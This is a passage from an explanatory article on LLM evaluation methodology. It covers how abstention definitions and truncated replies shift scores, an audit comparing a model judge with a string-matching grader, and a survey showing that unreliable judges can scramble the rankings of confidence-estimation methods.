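The large penalty magnifies the effect. At a 60% threshold, where an error loses 1.5 points, the definition of an abstention accounted for 0.117 of the 0.147 gap. Moon gives this breakdown only for OLMo 3, which abstained far more often than the other three families, so other models may not show a gap this large.

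Replies that a length limit cuts off raise the same problem. About 11% of OLMo 3's replies stopped early. Its score was −0.23 with the judge's grades for these replies, but it would have been −0.14 if they had all counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they had all counted as errors.

In an extreme case, an unfinished version of another model, SmolLM3, scored much higher than its successors. It scored +0.158, while the version from the next stage of training scored −1.083. The unfinished version hadn't learned to keep its answers short, so 99% of its replies ran into the length limit. The judge classed many of these as abstentions, which carried no penalty. Judging by the score alone, further training would seem to have made a cautious model much worse.

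### Which grader to trust

Two of Moon's seven main hypotheses had different outcomes when the program graded the answers than when the judge did. One was that models are more likely to answer when their stated confidence is above the threshold. The evidence supported this only when the judge did the grading, and the effect was small.

The other hypothesis was that models choose badly which questions to skip. Moon separately asked each model whether it knew the answer, and checked whether skipping the questions with the lowest ratings would have lost fewer correct answers. The results supported this hypothesis when the program graded the answers, but not when the judge did.

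Part of that reversal occurred because the test included different models under the two grading methods. The program found so few abstentions that Moon could calculate the result for only four of the 12 model versions. For those four, the average using the judge's grades was close to zero.

To find out which grader was more reliable, Moon labelled 300 replies without seeing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. A separate Claude model labelled the same replies, and the two sets of labels agreed 97.3% of the time before Moon settled the differences. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels:

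| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 replies on which the judge and the program disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge (Qwen3-30B) | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| Another model judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Program | 83.8% | 10.0% |

When the judge and the program disagreed, it was nearly always the program's labels that differed from the final ones, which is fairly strong evidence for trusting the judge over the program. Someone measuring how often models openly say "I don't know" might still prefer a rule based on explicit phrases, because the judge also counts evasive and truncated replies as abstentions.

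The judge was also less reliable on difficult replies. A smaller audit covered 100 replies from models that Moon had trained further, and half of the replies were chosen from kinds that were hard to grade. The judge matched the final labels 89% of the time. All of these figures come from one person's labels, which were adjusted after comparison with one model's labels.

### When grading errors change which method looks best

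Researchers also use grades to compare methods for estimating how likely an answer is to be right. Such a method might use the probability the model gave to its own words, the agreement among its repeated answers, or the confidence it states. A good method gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so comparing methods requires deciding which answers are right.

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to early 2026 that compare or use such methods, and found that 61 relied on automated judges. Only 14 of those 61 (23%) checked the judge against human grades. The judges included language models in 26 papers and programs that count overlapping words in 19.

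They then tested whether the choice of judge matters, using four language models' answers to three sets of 100 trivia questions. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they ranked seven methods by AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. They did this once with human grades and again with each automated judge, grouping the judges as good, medium or bad by how well they matched the human grades.

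With good judges, the truly best of the seven methods ranked 1.7 on average across the 12 combinations. With bad judges, it ranked 4.4 and the truly worst method ranked 4.1. A random ordering would give every method an average rank of 4, so the bad judges were no help in telling the best method from the worst.

The best methods usually lost the most AUROC when model judges replaced human graders. On one set of ambiguous questions, the best method for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.79 with human grades. This fell by 0.06 with good judges and by 0.37 with bad ones, and the larger drop made the method look worse than chance. The worst method's AUROC on the same questions rose from 0.52 to 0.62 with bad judges.

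Suppose a method's confidence separates right and wrong answers perfectly. Whenever the judge mislabels a right answer as wrong, the method appears to have been confident in an error, which lowers its score. Mislabeling does not lower the score of a method that assigns confidence at random, because random confidence fits incorrect labels as well as it fits correct ones.

Many of the bad judges were strict string-matching programs, so these results shouldn't be applied directly to modern model judges. Good overall agreement with human grades also didn't guarantee a reliable ranking of methods. Judges with nearly the same agreement could rank the methods quite differently, because the ranking also depended on whether their mistakes fell on confident or unconfident answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether a judge ranks methods the way people do, as well as whether it gives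 the same grades. In their tests, about 100 human grades per combination were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

They graded answers only as correct or incorrect and didn't examine hedging. But hedged answers could easily cause the kind of mistake they describe, because models probably hedge more when they are unsure. If a judge rejects right answers that contain "I'm not sure", as several judges did in tests that added hedges to graded answers, its mistakes will fall mostly on low-confidence answers. A method that only detects hedging would then appear better at predicting errors than it is, because it would partly be predicting the judge's bias.
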